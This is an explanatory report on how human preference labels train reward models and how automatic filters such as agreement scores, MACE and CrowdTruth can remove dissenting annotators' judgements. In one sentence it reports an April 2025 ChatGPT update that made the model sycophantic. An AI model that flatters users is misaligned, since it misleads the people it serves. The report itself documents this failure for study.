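# Whether automated filtering of human feedback removes minority viewpoints from AI models

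## How human feedback trains a model and where it is filtered

A large language model begins as a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which relies partly on human feedback. People read the model's answers and mark which ones are better. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). These annotators, also called raters or labellers, are mostly paid contractors. They sometimes misread instructions, hurry, guess or click the wrong button, so developers clean the judgements before training on them, and much of the cleaning is automatic. Many cleaning rules treat disagreement between annotators as a sign of error, but an annotator who reads carefully and reaches an unusual conclusion also disagrees with the others.

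### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user asks whether parents should read their teenager's private messages. The model writes two answers. Answer A advises against it to preserve trust, and answer B recommends it when the parents fear for the child's safety. An annotator labels A the better answer. The prompt, the two answers and the label make up a preference pair, the basic unit of preference data.

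*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) documents the whole process of training InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT, on human feedback. To speed up the work, about 40 contractors each ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt instead of comparing two. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one prompt yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The training set for this step covered about 33,000 prompts. The researchers dropped any pair that a contractor ranked as equal, so the training set contained no judgements of "no difference".

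The pairs train a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score r. The Bradley-Terry formula links scores to labels:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The probability that an annotator prefers A depends only on how much higher A's score is than B's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the labels in the data as probable as possible under the formula.

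Suppose ten annotators judge the pair about the teenager's messages, and seven choose A and three choose B. If these were the only labels, the best fit would put A ahead by ln(7/3), about 0.85 points, because the formula then returns 70%. If a cleaning rule deletes the three labels for B, a larger lead always fits better, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart until other data or a technical limit stops it. Training then treats a question that divided the annotators as settled. The formula also ignores who gave each label, so it gives the same result for seven people who always favour privacy and three who always favour safety as for ten people who each waver between the two.

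In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises the score minus a penalty, weighted by a constant β, for drifting from the starting model. The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. For InstructGPT, this step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The reward model replaced the annotators, so anything it had not learned from them could not enter at this step.

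Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that under this objective, an answer's score equals β times the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model, plus a term that cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) substitutes this expression for rA and rB in the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Deleting a pair therefore affects training under both methods.

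### How much of the feedback still comes from people

Developers can also ask a language model to compare the answers, a practice known as AI feedback. Rafailov and colleagues described a version in which people write only a rubric and the model does the labelling. Documents from 2025 and 2026 show that developers still use human comparisons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers and states that post-training aims at the values in Claude's constitution, the company's published set of principles. In its model report on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic (2026) adds that the training mix may include user data from feedback or bug reports.

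OpenAI also draws on several kinds of human judgement. It reported that an April 2025 ChatGPT update, which made the model sycophantic, had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also tests candidate models on small groups of users and looks at which answers they prefer side by side. Simon Willison's blog post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* quotes OpenAI's description of an earlier training step, fine-tuning on ideal responses that humans wrote. OpenAI names users, human trainers and researchers as sources of training data for GPT-5.6, and human-generated text alongside synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. It reports filtering for quality in both cases.

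It is harder to tell how far AI feedback has replaced human feedback. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, an outside assessment of what the company discloses, gave Anthropic no credit for disclosing the sources and purposes of its synthetic data or the purposes and techniques of its data processing. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it is proprietary. OpenAI's descriptions are similarly general. Human comparisons are still used, but outsiders don't know what share of the feedback they make up or what rules are used to clean them. Most of what researchers know about filtering comes from public datasets.

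### Measuring agreement

Most of those rules start from inter-annotator agreement, that is, how often annotators give the same label to the same item. The raw percentage misleads, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (po − pe)/(1 − pe)

Here po is the observed share of agreement and pe is the share expected by chance. If two annotators judge the same 100 pairs, give the same label on 80, and each pick the first answer 70 times, po is 0.80. By chance, they would both pick the first answer in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and the second in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so pe is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

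The InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 if they chose each side equally often. This is "moderate" on one common scale, but Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) point out in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* that the boundaries on such scales are arbitrary. They also warn against treating low agreement as low quality, since some tasks are subjective and have no single correct label. Kappa is calculated only from whether labels match, so it can't be used to tell why annotators disagreed.

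### Where judgements drop out

A filter, in the sense used from here on, is an automatic rule that removes, flips or down-weights labels, items or annotators before training. (Choosing annotators often involves some human judgement too, but the agreement scores behind the choice work in the same way.) Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or validation, and counted the quality measures in them. Their percentages below refer to the papers with manual annotation. They describe research practice up to 2022 and not the in-house data of AI companies. Data can disappear at six points:

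1. Choosing annotators. Applicants label a test set, and the developer hires those whose labels match a key. Ouyang and colleagues compared candidates with the researchers' own labels and applied a soft cutoff of 75% agreement, both for flagging sensitive text and for ranking answers. Klie and colleagues found qualification tests in 18% of papers.
2. Dismissing annotators. A rule measures how far each person departs from the majority, or from control questions with known answers, and the developer removes those who depart too far. Some form of removal appeared in 13% of papers. Klie and colleagues recommend that someone else then redo the dismissed person's work, in which case all of that person's labels go, including the ones nobody disputed.
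3. Dropping outlying labels. Several people rate the same answer, and a rule discards the rating that lies furthest from the rest. The item stays in the dataset and looks less disputed than it was.
4. Dropping contested items. If annotators give clearly different labels, the whole item goes, with the majority's labels as well as the minority's. Filtering by agreement appeared in 9% of papers.
5. Model-based removal or flipping. A language model or a reward model scores both answers, and if the one that the annotator rejected scores higher, the label counts as wrong. The rule then deletes the pair or reverses the label. Reversal goes further than deletion, since it turns the annotator's judgement into evidence for the opposite view.
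6. Down-weighting. The label stays but counts for less. A method that Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979 estimates each annotator's pattern of errors from everyone's labels together and weights the labels accordingly. Someone who regularly departs from the consensus can lose most of their influence while every label remains on file.

Filtering at the fifth point has become more common as more capable models have become available. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data. It treats a dataset as a mixture of reliable and unreliable pairs, where a pair is unreliable if its label prefers the answer that is in fact worse. Cleaning means removing or correcting the unreliable pairs. This works well for arithmetic questions, but in the case of the teenager's messages, the annotators disagree about whether one answer is in fact better, and the definition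 has no category for such pairs.

These steps do not necessarily make a pool of annotators more uniform. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors without the screening test, and its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more than the screened group did. They also preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the older model it was built on, at about the same rate as the screened group. Screening did not visibly narrow opinion, at least on average across mostly uncontroversial requests. Recruitment may matter more. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the researchers wrote that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people". Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) surveyed 95 papers in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* and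 considered it still unclear how to collect unbiased feedback on highly subjective questions.

### Filtering and aggregation

Minority judgements can also be lost without any filter. Aggregation combines several labels for an item into one, usually by majority vote or by averaging. A majority vote turns the pair with seven votes for A and three for B into a single label for A, which has the same effect on the reward model as deleting the three votes for B. Klie and colleagues found majority voting in 34% of the papers where combining labels was applicable, and they repeat an earlier warning that it can exclude valid minority views.

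Aggregation combines all the collected labels, so a developer who keeps the individual labels can later count the dissenters or combine the labels another way. HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated answers, first included only average scores and later added the individual annotations. Filtering removes labels before they are combined. Suppose five annotators split three to two, and a rule removes the two in the minority. Before the removal, 4 of the 10 possible pairs of annotators agreed. Afterwards all 3 remaining pairs agree, so a vote is unanimous, and an agreement score computed at that stage looks excellent because the dissenting labels are gone.

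Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) observe in *Position* that the major public preference datasets carry either one annotator's label or one consensus label per item, although in two datasets with several labels per item, more than 30% of the examples contain disagreement. In the many datasets with only one annotator's label per item, no majority vote is possible and disagreement is invisible. The reward model does the averaging instead, by fitting one set of scores to everybody.

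### The question under test

Two terms need fixing. A minority viewpoint here means a pattern of dissenting judgements that some annotators share, where a dissenting judgement is a considered label that differs from what most annotators chose. The people who share it need not belong to one demographic group. Annotators who consistently put a teenager's safety above privacy would qualify if most of their colleagues did the reverse, whatever their age or nationality; a single odd click would not. A value model means any learned model of what people prefer or value, which in practice is usually a reward model. (Reinforcement learning has a separate "value function", which estimates how much reward is still to come, and the term does not refer to that.)

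Automatic filtering of human feedback removes minority viewpoints from value models, and from the assistants that developers train with them, only if three conditions hold. Filters must remove considered disagreement as well as mistakes. They must also remove a larger share of labels from some viewpoints than from others, since removing the same share from each would shrink the dataset without changing the balance of opinion. Finally, the resulting model must differ from one trained on the unfiltered labels with the same aggregation method. Without that comparison, a researcher who finds a minority viewpoint missing from a model cannot tell whether the filter removed it or aggregation would have hidden it anyway.

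## Telling a labelling error from a dissenting judgement

A label for answer B in the pair about the teenager's private messages looks the same whether the annotator chose it by mistake or after careful thought. Whether a filter can remove mistakes without also removing dissenting judgements depends on what other data the developer collected.

If everyone in a group of annotators prefers A to B but picks the wrong answer 20% of the time, one label from each person yields about 80% A and 20% B. A group that makes no mistakes yields the same split if a fifth of its members always prefer B. No calculation on these labels alone can tell the two groups apart. Deleting the B labels would remove mistakes from the first group's data, but it would remove the honest answers of a fifth of the second group.

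### Asking the same people twice

Everyone then answers the question again, after enough time to forget their earlier answer. If mistakes on the two occasions are independent, 4% of the error-prone group (0.2 × 0.2) choose B both times, 64% choose A both times and 32% switch. In the divided group, 20% choose B both times, 80% choose A both times and nobody switches.

Real groups contain both mistakes and dissent. Suppose a share d of the annotators prefer B, and everyone errs with probability e. The share who switch is 2e(1 − e), whatever the value of d, so the switching rate reveals e. The share of B labels in a single round is b = d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e, and therefore

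d = (b − e)/(1 − 2e)

If 18% of people switch labels between rounds and 18% of the labels in each round are B, then the error rate (e) and the share of people who prefer B (d) are both 0.10. A B label from one round then has a 50% chance of coming from someone who prefers B. If the same person chooses B in both rounds, the chance that they prefer it is 90%.

The calculation assumes that everyone errs equally often and that errors don't repeat. An annotator who misreads an instruction the same way both times looks like a dissenter. Switching answers doesn't prove an error either. If everyone weakly prefers A and picks it four times in five, the result is the same 64%, 32% and 4% as in the error-prone group, although nobody has made a mistake.

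*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in general terms. In its model, a label depends on the meaning that annotators share for an item, the item's ambiguity, the annotator's general habits (such as strictness), the annotator's stable personal reading of that item (δ), and a momentary slip (σ). When each annotator labels each item only once, δ and σ appear as a single deviation. Having the same annotators label the same items again can separate the two, because δ stays the same and σ changes.

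### Four kinds of response

Survey researchers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times correlated only weakly. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion and to answer anyway, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant; such answers are called non-attitudes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, applies this research to preference data and sorts responses into four types by how much each reveals about the annotator's values.

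| Type | What lies behind the label | Typical sign | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion; the task demands an answer | Very different ratings of the same item at different times | Exclude or down-weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Ratings that shift with wording or context | Improve the question; interpret with caution |
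| Measurement artifact | Confusion, inattention or a faulty task | Illogical ratings, or choices that depend on the order of the answers | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully settled | Similar ratings across times, wordings and orders | Train on it; use methods that represent disagreement |

A developer can test whether a rater is consistent by repeating an item in a later session, rewording it without changing its meaning, or swapping the order of the two answers. It can also compare one person's ratings on several items that concern the same value. On a 100-point scale, the paper treats ratings within 15 points of each other as the same. Repeating 5% of the items in a job of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each would add $250 to a cost of $5,000.

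All these tests check annotators against their own answers, so nobody fails merely for disagreeing with colleagues. But the types are harder to separate in practice than in the table. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference that is worth training on. A developer who excludes every unstable response would lose that preference.

The tests also miss an important case, in which annotators consistently apply different readings of the same criterion. One annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third wants steps to act on. Each passes every consistency check because each sticks to one reading, but they are answering different questions. To detect this, a developer has to interview annotators or check statistically whether an item works differently in different groups. The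 paper treats the problem as a fault in the question that should be fixed before anyone builds personalised models. But it also notes that annotators weigh the trade-offs within "helpfulness" according to their values. Someone who reads "helpful" as "supportive" may do so because support matters more to them. Rewriting the criterion as "informative" would then decide the disagreement against that person, even though no labels were deleted.

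### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues drew their evidence from two public datasets in which the same person rated similar material more than once. One was *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, for which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, and the researchers encouraged them to raise values and controversies in many of the conversations. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. They had no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

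Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges in which the same person had rated both. In 136 of these pairs, or 19.9%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. The rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted, and an appendix reports 54.9% for a wider pool of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. If that pool includes different answers to the same prompt, many of the gaps in scores reflect ordinary preferences between answers. The paper's figure for the median PRISM annotator, 56.4%, is close to the wider pool's rate and may reflect such preferences too.

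The researchers then kept only the cases where the person, prompt, answer and model were all identical. That left 44 inconsistent pairs, with scores 15 to 90 points apart and 35 on average. They classified these by hand:

- 25 (57%) were non-attitudes. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
- 14 (32%) were constructed preferences. Someone gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced once and evasive the other time.
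- Four (9%) were measurement artifacts. In one, the model had merely repeated the user's question, and the annotator scored this failure at 1 and at 47.
- One (2%) was a genuine but unsettled preference, about a model that agreed with a political statement.

These percentages describe only the inconsistent pairs, not PRISM as a whole, because the researchers did not classify consistent ratings. The coders also based the categories partly on content. They considered whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about such an exchange, and they classified all 18 greetings and similar formulas as non-attitudes. Another 8 cases were factual questions, and only 4 were value-laden. The sample therefore provides little evidence of how often people lack an opinion on contested moral questions, where a minority viewpoint is most likely to matter.

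After the opening turn in PRISM, participants saw two answers from the same model side by side, and short answers can be identical. Some of the repeated ratings may therefore be of identical answers shown on the same screen, which would make them a poor test of whether ratings are stable over time.

Inattention could also explain all such findings, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), a much smaller study, supports them. An expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's function in the story, using a scheme she had designed herself, then repeated the work weeks or months later. She placed the boundaries in much the same places, but her labels agreed with her earlier ones at a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.29. Three families of language models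 reached 0.50 to 0.85, although their repeat runs followed almost at once. One expert and three myths can't support a general claim, but the result suggests that unstable labels aren't necessarily careless. A filter that rewards self-consistency alone might also favour annotators who let a chatbot do their work.

### Similar prompts in PluriHarms

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, following their own values. They had used a language model to write variants of each starting prompt in eleven steps from harmless to clearly harmful, and when choosing the final prompts they favoured the middle of the range, where people disagree most.

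No prompt appears twice in PluriHarms, so Ghafouri and colleagues used ratings of similar prompts instead. Seven pairs of prompts were close enough in meaning to compare, which gave 673 pairs of ratings. In 240 of these, or 35.7%, the two ratings were at least 15 points apart.

That figure overstates the inconsistency, because the researchers judged that four of the seven prompt pairs differed in substance. In one pair, for example, one prompt asked for a more graphic account of animal abuse than the other.

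The paper's counts imply that in 106 of the 240 cases, annotators rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as a careful annotator should.

The remaining three prompt pairs are better evidence, because they make the same request in different words. Of their 281 pairs of ratings, 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In the four prompt pairs that differ in substance, 7.9% of the pairs of ratings went more than 15 points in the wrong direction. Together, these clear inconsistencies make up 11.6% of the 673 pairs of ratings. Even this figure depends on one researcher's view of which prompts are equivalent. Annotators rated the two reactor prompts 79.6 and 64.7 on average, so some of them may have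 seen a real difference.

### What happens when inconsistent annotators go

Ghafouri and colleagues next examined what removing inconsistent annotators would do to harm judgements. For this they needed a score for every annotator. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of one person's ratings within a theme / variance expected from a random selection of the same person's ratings

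A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the others did. The correlation between an annotator's ratio and mean harm rating was −0.65. The paper concludes that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements and doesn't cancel out when a developer averages the ratings.

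However, the ratio measures how widely someone's ratings vary across different prompts, not across repeats of the same prompt. Li and colleagues had deliberately graded those prompts by harm. Take five prompts about self-harm, from a worried parent's question to a request for a method. An annotator who rates all five between 85 and 100 gets a low ratio and a high average. Another who rates them 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 gets a higher ratio and a lower average, although this person may be drawing careful distinctions. The 13-point gap could therefore come partly from the measure itself. Whatever its cause, a developer who drops annotators with high ratios to remove noise would also move the dataset towards a stricter idea of harm, by removing more from one viewpoint than from another.

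To test whether this changes decisions, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50. According to the paper's summary, filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, however, 17 of the 150 prompts flip if only the more consistent half of annotators votes, and 11 flip if only the less consistent half does. The 18.6% figure appears to add these two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. If so, removing only the less consistent half would flip about 11% of prompts.

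There is little evidence that such a filter mainly excludes particular social groups. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict the inconsistency ratio of 97 annotators from age, gender, ethnicity, education, income, politics, religion and psychological traits, and none of these had more than a small effect. The harm theme accounted for over four times as much of the variance as differences between annotators did. Small group effects remain possible with so few people. Traits did help to predict the harm ratings themselves in the analysis by Li and colleagues, but they explained only about 2% of the variance. The filter would still reduce the influence of permissive annotators, whatever groups they belong to.

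It is also unclear whether filtering by consistency produces better models. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they call the effect on reward model performance an open question.

### Asking annotators to explain and reconsider

A repeated label shows whether a judgement is stable, but not whether the annotator has a reason for it. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) therefore collected explanations as well. The task was natural language inference, in which annotators decide whether a sentence follows from a premise (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The 500 items came from a collection known for disagreement. Four annotators gave each item one or more labels and wrote a sentence to justify each label, producing 1,933 explanations.

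At least a month later, the same four people judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still endorses their own explanation for it. Colleagues' opinions do not affect this.

In one example, the first sentence says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neutral" because a low price implies nothing about the highest price, and both later stood by their choice. Another chose "contradiction" because the text gives cents, not dollars. This annotator later rejected their own explanation, although two colleagues accepted it. The label is therefore an error, and a majority vote among the colleagues would have kept it.

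Annotators endorsed 88.6% of their own explanations. Of the 878 different labels across the 500 items, 749 were accepted and 129 counted as errors. Removing the errors raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on a scale similar to kappa. The items still had 1.5 accepted labels on average, so much of the disagreement didn't come from mistakes. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) prefers the word "variation" for such cases because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all hold.

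Chew and colleagues reanalysed the VariErr data with two definitions of error. When an error meant departing from the consensus, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error that clear items had. When it meant an annotator later rejecting their own explanation, ambiguous items had only 0.68 times the odds. A filter based on consensus would therefore remove the most labels from the items where annotators are most likely to stand by their choices. The ninefold difference is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used the annotation patterns themselves to identify ambiguous items. Chew and colleagues also warn that stable differences between annotators don't prove a difference in values. Two people may regularly agree because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples.

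In VariErr, annotators read their colleagues' reasons before judging, so some may have given up a defensible minority label, while others may have defended a mistake. The work took each of the four annotators about 41 hours, or roughly 20 minutes of combined labour per item. The task, inference about short texts, is also narrower than comparing chatbot answers. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two preference datasets, which attributed fewer than 25% of disagreements to pure annotation error.

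### Own views or a rulebook

Both the repeat test and VariErr take the annotator's own judgement as the standard, which is not always what developers want. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive from prescriptive tasks. In a descriptive task, annotators give their own views, and the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey. In a prescriptive task, they apply someone else's rulebook. A social media company that trains a moderation model on its content policy needs labels that follow that policy, whatever the annotators think of it.

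The researchers showed how much the choice matters by having three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. People who gave their personal feeling agreed 73.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.20. People who applied detailed guidelines agreed 93.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. A control group given only a short definition of hate speech agreed no more than the people who gave their own views (72.5%, kappa 0.15). The same posts tended to cause disagreement within both of these groups, so the control group had probably fallen back on personal judgement.

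What counts as an error depends on the task. In the divided group described earlier, a fifth of the people choose B both times because they put the teenager's safety first. If the developer wants the annotators' own views, none of those labels is an error. But if a rulebook states that privacy comes first unless there is a specific sign of danger, and the prompt mentions none, every B label is wrong, even though the annotators are sincere, consistent and able to explain themselves. On a careful second look, they might accept that they misapplied the rule and still disagree with it.

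In a rulebook task, low agreement between annotators is a reason to check whether they misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear. Röttger and colleagues argue that in an own-view task, low agreement can at best measure how subjective the question is.

A rulebook moves the decision about minority viewpoints from the filter to the people who write the rules. They may ignore views outside the majority, so a rulebook does not protect those views. Outsiders can at least read a published rule and object to it, which they cannot do when a filter deletes a label. Rulebooks also have gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgement.

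Much human feedback falls between the two kinds of task. Annotators receive broad criteria such as "helpful" or "harmless", much like the short definition given to the control group. If the developer then filters their labels for agreement, it treats personal judgements as errors in applying an unwritten rule.

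## Removing annotators who disagree with the rest

A developer that can't tell which labels are mistakes can judge the annotators instead. A program scores each annotator, and the developer discards every label from anyone who scores below a cutoff. Crowdworkers often earn a fixed amount per task, so some, whom researchers call spammers, click through without reading. A test of self-consistency would miss a spammer who always clicks the same answer, so many scores compare annotators with one another, which can also lead to the removal of careful annotators who disagree with the rest.

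### Average agreement

The simplest score is the share of items on which an annotator's label matches a colleague's, averaged over all colleagues. Suppose eleven people each decide whether ten chatbot answers are harmful. Eight of them give identical labels, marking eight answers harmless and two harmful. Two others read just as carefully but judge harm differently, marking four of those eight answers harmful and one of the other two harmless. The last person is a spammer who marks every answer harmless.

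| Number of items | Eight majority annotators | Two dissenters | Spammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | no | no | no |
| 4 | no | yes | no |
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 1 | yes | no | no |

A majority annotator agrees with the seven others in the majority on every item, with the two dissenters on half the items and with the spammer on 80% of them, for an average agreement of (7 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 0.8)/10 = 0.88. A dissenter agrees with the eight majority annotators on half the items, with the other dissenter on every item and with the spammer on half, for an average of (8 × 0.5 + 1 + 0.5)/10 = 0.55. The spammer's average is (8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.5)/10 = 0.74.

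A developer who drops the two lowest-scoring annotators removes both dissenters and keeps the spammer. Four items on which the dissenters had objected now look unanimous, and the only disagreement left in the dataset comes from the spammer, who never read the answers.

The spammer scores well because "no" is the usual answer, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Someone who always says "no" matches every other annotator as often as chance predicts, so the spammer's kappa with everyone is 0. But the dissenters' kappa with each majority annotator is also 0, because they match on half of the items and chance predicts half (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5). The dissenters' average kappa is above 0 only because they agree perfectly with each other, and it is still just 0.10, compared with 0.70 for the majority annotators.

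Removing the annotator with the lowest kappa correctly removes only the spammer. Removing the lowest three also removes both dissenters. A developer who doesn't know how many spammers there are might cut at the widest gap in the scores, which is between 0.10 and 0.70. A dissenter with no ally would score 0, the same as the spammer.

### MACE

In 2013, Dirk Hovy and colleagues proposed a more elaborate score, Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation (MACE). It estimates the true labels and the quality of the annotators together, without an answer key. MACE describes each annotator by a competence θ and a spamming strategy ζ. The annotator gives the true label with probability θ, and otherwise ignores the item and picks a label at random according to ζ, a list of probabilities such as "90% no, 10% yes". A program looks for the true labels, competences and strategies that make the collected labels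 most probable.

The best fit for the eleven annotators treats the majority's answers as true and gives the majority a competence of 1. It correctly gives the spammer a competence of 0 and a strategy of "100% no". The dissenters also get a competence of 0, with a strategy of "50% no, 50% yes", because they say "no" to half of the items the majority accepts and half of those it rejects. MACE therefore models each dissenter as answering by coin toss. But the two dissenters agree on all ten items, which would happen by coin toss only once in 1,024 tries. MACE can't take this agreement into account because it assumes that annotators answer independently of one another once the true label is known.

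MACE weights each annotator's labels by competence when estimating the true ones, as *What is the ground truth?* (2021) points out. It does not remove any annotators, but a developer can rank them by competence and drop the lowest.

### CrowdTruth

In *CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018), Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues set out to preserve disagreement that comes from ambiguous material. Their worker quality score is a product:

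worker quality = agreement with other workers × agreement with the aggregate

The first factor averages a worker's pairwise agreement with other workers. The second compares the worker's answer to each item with the combined answers of everyone else. Both give less weight to items on which people disagree, so an unusual answer to an unclear item lowers a worker's score only slightly. The first factor also gives less weight to agreement with low-scoring workers. Because each score depends on the others, a program starts them all at 1 and recalculates until they stabilize.

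In the first round, the majority annotators in the example score 0.86, the spammer 0.60 and the dissenters 0.31. The dissenters score lower than they do under plain agreement because the formula multiplies two measures that are both low for them. The second round gives disputed items less weight, which raises the scores of both the dissenters and the spammer, but the spammer still scores higher than the dissenters.

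| Score | Each majority annotator | Each dissenter | Spammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Average kappa | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| MACE competence | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CrowdTruth quality, first round | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

The allowance for ambiguity protects workers most when opinion splits evenly and least when only a small minority disagrees. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) gives the example of an item on which 19 of 20 workers choose the same label. The item counts as clear, so the one worker who disagrees receives a heavy penalty, while workers who split evenly on an item receive a lighter one.

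Dumitrache and colleagues suggest that agreement between workers can help to identify "communities of thought". The pairwise figures can reveal such a community, since the two dissenters match each other on every item, but the average hides it by mixing that perfect match with nine poor ones.

### What happened with real spammers

The eleven annotators are invented, and real spammers might be easier to catch. Researchers rarely keep the labels of people they exclude, so this is difficult to study. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) considered 22 datasets and found only two that still had both the excluded labels and a record of who the spammers were.

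- DICES-350 comes from a project on the safety of chatbot conversations. All 123 annotators rated the same 350 items on a three-point scale, and its creators marked 19 of them (15%) as spammers.
- The MTurk survey asked 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, 16 questions about their experiences there. They answered on a seven-point scale, and 40 of them (19%) counted as spammers.

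Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators by average kappa, by MACE competence, by CrowdTruth quality and at random, then removed more and more people from the bottom of each list. They tracked how many people each cutoff correctly classified as spammers or honest annotators. They also measured the remaining variation in the labels by standard deviation and by entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives an item the same label and rises as the labels become more varied. They then compared the remaining labels with those of the honest annotators alone. The measures for this comparison included the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the two groups' mean ratings of an item, and the KL divergence, which compares the whole spread of labels.

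A program that removes nobody correctly classifies 104 of the 123 people in DICES-350, or 85%, and 81% of those in the MTurk survey. Removing a spammer adds one correct classification and removing an honest annotator subtracts one, so accuracy exceeds this baseline only while spammers make up more than half of those removed. In the MTurk survey, no method beat the baseline at any cutoff. In DICES-350, kappa and MACE beat it when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators and did best at 2% to 4%, while CrowdTruth soon fell below it.

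CrowdTruth also reduced entropy the most, and MACE and kappa reduced it less. Removing people who click at random would also lower entropy, so a fall doesn't prove that honest opinions were lost. The mean absolute error is better evidence, and all the methods eventually increased it. In the MTurk survey it changed little until 5% of annotators had been removed, and in DICES-350 it rose much faster under CrowdTruth than under the other methods. The KL divergence results were less clear, with large fluctuations in DICES-350.

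Fleisig and colleagues conclude that developers should remove fewer than 5% of annotators on the basis of their labels. This limit protects honest dissenters mainly by leaving most spammers in the data. It allows at most 6 removals in DICES-350 and 10 in the MTurk survey, so even a ranking that placed every spammer ahead of every honest annotator would leave 13 of the 19 spammers in the first and 30 of the 40 in the second.

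### Why spammers can look more reliable than honest annotators

Some earlier researchers expected spammers to answer randomly, while others expected repeated patterns from people trying to finish quickly. In these two datasets, most spammers were statistically indistinguishable from honest annotators. The few who stood out, most clearly in DICES-350, kept giving the same answer, so their answers had unusually low entropy compared with those of honest annotators, whose answers vary because the items differ.

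To test how much this matters, Fleisig and colleagues replaced the real spammers with two artificial kinds. One kind answered at random, and all three methods detected it well. These included MACE, which Ba, Mancenido and colleagues (2024), in *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection*, had described as suited only to spammers who always pick a favourite answer. MACE can also represent random guessing, as a strategy that gives every answer equal probability.

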